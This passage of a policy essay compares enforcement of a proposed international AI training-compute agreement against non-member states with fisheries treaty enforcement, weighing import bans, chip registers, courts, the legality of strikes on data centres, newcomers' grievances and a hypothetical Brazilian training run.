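Trager and colleagues would also ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries. This is the AI counterpart of a catch certificate, and it would be harder to enforce. Customs officers can inspect a container of tuna, but a company that uses a foreign model to write its software or design its drugs may leave no trace of the model in the product. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect that export rules would have to adapt.

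Losing customers also matters only to a state outside the agreement that wants to sell AI products abroad. An import ban would hardly affect a government that trained a large model for its army, its intelligence service or its own industries. The certification plan also covers only civilian AI.

Members could threaten the outsider's other exports instead, such as its steel or soybeans. That would hurt more but would be harder to defend in a trade dispute. The World Trade Organization's exception for exhaustible natural resources, which protects some fishing measures, does not obviously apply to AI. Members would probably have to rely on the exception for essential security interests, and other governments would worry about how broadly it might be applied.

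Blacklists look more promising, because the things worth listing are scarce. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a register of who owns AI chips, with a unique number for each chip. Like a ship's IMO number, it would still identify the hardware after a sale to a company in another country. States could also list data centres and firms, and suppliers could then refuse them parts, finance and technical help. Skilled people are scarce too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies together employ around 5,000 technical researchers, so a state outside the agreement that lost access to foreign experts might have trouble replacing them.

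Trager and colleagues take some encouragement from the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They caution that money laundering itself is hard to measure. The European Union's yellow and red cards have a similar limitation, since a country can pass the right laws and then do little to enforce them.

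### Courts

Compulsory courts are the least useful way to hold outside states to the thresholds. The draft treaty provides no court even for parties, and leaves the United States and China to decide disputes between them. A treaty with something like Part VIII of the 1995 Agreement would work better among its members, but they still could not sue an outsider, just as neither fishing treaty lets anyone sue Peru.

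A state could still bring a claim about cross-border harm before the International Court of Justice if both sides had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China accepts it in general, so neither could use that route. Japan and Mexico both do, subject to conditions, so Japan might be able to sue Mexico over a training run. Japan would then have to prove that the duty it relied on exists, which is uncertain.

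The lack of a court also hurts outsiders. Belize can sue if it is refused entry to a fishery, but a state that thought an AI agreement had unfairly shut it out could only complain to the governments that excluded it.

### When one run is enough

Overfishing does its damage gradually. When one state leaves the three-state fishery, the other two still earn two-thirds of what they did before, and they can cut their own catch further if the stock is in danger. By contrast, Scher and colleagues argue that a single superintelligent system, built anywhere, could end human life. If they are right, restraint by every other state could not make up for one outsider's training run.

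An agreement would then need a success rate that no fisheries organization has approached. Suppose ten states remain outside, and each has a 1% chance every year of completing a disastrous training run. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does so within ten years is about 63%. A fisheries organization that kept 99% of outsiders away each year would be doing better than all the others.

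How much this matters depends on whether crossing the threshold is itself dangerous. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level they expect to be dangerous, so a training run just above it would probably do no great harm, and other states would have time to respond. People who think superintelligence is far off, or that developers can control it, will also see an outsider's run as closer to an ordinary overcatch, which gives the outsider an unfair advantage but can be corrected.

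The margin shrinks with time, however. Each year, developers have needed only about a third of the computing they needed the year before to reach a given level of ability. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years. The draft treaty restricts research to slow this trend, but that restriction also applies only to parties. Scher and colleagues expected in 2025 that an agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before the next closest competitor undermined it.

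High stakes could make an AI training agreement easier to enforce than a fisheries agreement in one respect. No single government gains enough from a healthy tuna stock to pay for policing an ocean, but if the United States or China believed that a non-member's model threatened its survival, it would probably act without waiting for others to share the cost.

The same belief makes force more tempting, and the draft goes well beyond fisheries law in allowing it. Article XII describes strikes on data centres as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The parties also promise one another not to treat such strikes as aggression, but a state outside the agreement has made no such promise and would keep all its rights against the state that bombed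 it.

### The newcomer's complaint

A threshold chosen by the leading states would provoke the objection Serdy made about fishing quotas. Those states could go on using the models they have already trained above the proposed limit, while a country that hoped to build its first large model next year would have to abandon the plan. This looks a lot like dividing a fishery by past catches, and even more like the abstention doctrine of the 1950s.

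The draft's terms of entry would not reassure such a country, which would have to accept more than most fisheries organizations ask of a new member. It would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site for any training run above 10²² FLOP. The United States and China could also amend the treaty between themselves, and the changes would apply to every member.

One reasonable reply is that the ban on new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would also apply to the United States and China, which would be giving up the most. By contrast, members of a fisheries organization usually keep fishing when they tell a newcomer to stay away. Another reply is that Scher and colleagues leave room for the council to expand, and expect states with enough bargaining power to negotiate for a place on it. Trager and colleagues would also give countries without advanced AI industries seats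 on the board of their proposed organization, which would offer to monitor firms for governments that lack the staff.

Members of an AI agreement can also offer outsiders access to models, which is easier to share than fish. A tonne of tuna given to Senegal is a tonne that Japan can't catch, whereas an AI company can serve users in both countries with the same model. Serving them takes chips, but existing members still give up much less by sharing access than by sharing a quota. That ought to ease the new member problem, though a government that wants to control its own models rather than rely on someone else's would still have a grievance.

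### A training run in Brazil

Suppose an agreement like Scher and colleagues' is in force and Brazil has stayed out. A Brazilian company imported 10,000 H100s before the embargo began, for roughly $310 million at 2025 prices. It now starts a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, 100 times the threshold, with its government's approval. At the speeds used above, the run will cross the threshold on the second day and finish after about 117 days.

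| Tool | What it could do | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Join-or-abstain rule | Stop the run only if Brazil accepts the rule | Whenever Brazil agrees |
| Duty to prevent harm | Support a protest and a request for safety tests | Days to send, with no deadline for an answer |
| Inspection | Confirm from outside that the site is active, or enter if Brazil consents | Days or weeks |
| Chip embargo | Prevent expansion and the replacement of broken chips | At once, but the run continues |
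| Locks on the chips, if they have them | Shut the chips down | When their permission expires |
| Import bans and sanctions | Raise the cost to Brazil | Weeks or months to adopt, longer to have an effect |
| Blacklist | Cut the company off from suppliers, lenders and customers | Probably weeks |
| Court order | Tell Brazil to suspend the run | No court has clear jurisdiction |

Even if a court could hear the case, speed would be a problem. The fastest order in the high-seas fishing disputes took 43 days, by which time the training run would be more than a third complete and about 37 times over the threshold. Japan could make up for its extra tuna by catching less in later years, but training less later would not undo a model Brazil had already trained. Brazil could delete the model, though nobody could be certain that no copy remained.

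The result would be different if the company were renting its chips. If the chips were in Malaysia, and Malaysia had joined the agreement, its government could order the data centre to disconnect the company the same day. The present US rule might not achieve this, because its remote-access provision covers customers from China and other embargoed countries, which do not include Brazil. However, the data centre may have needed a licence to get the chips.

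Timing matters as much for chips the company owns. A supplier that refused the order before delivery might delay the project by years, but once the chips are running in Brazil, the embargo mostly affects the next project. The agreement's members should count the chips in every outside state when the agreement begins, and offer to buy back or supervise the large clusters.

Short of sabotage or an attack, only Brazil's own government could reliably stop this training run once it had started. Governments can act quickly when they want to, as South Africa did when it asked its operator to stop fishing on the South Tasman Rise within five days of the Australian surveillance flight. Brazil would have nearly four months to make a similar request, and the other states could use that time to persuade it, perhaps with sanctions. An offer of supervised chips, access to the leading models and a vote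 on the threshold might work sooner, because members could make it in the first week.
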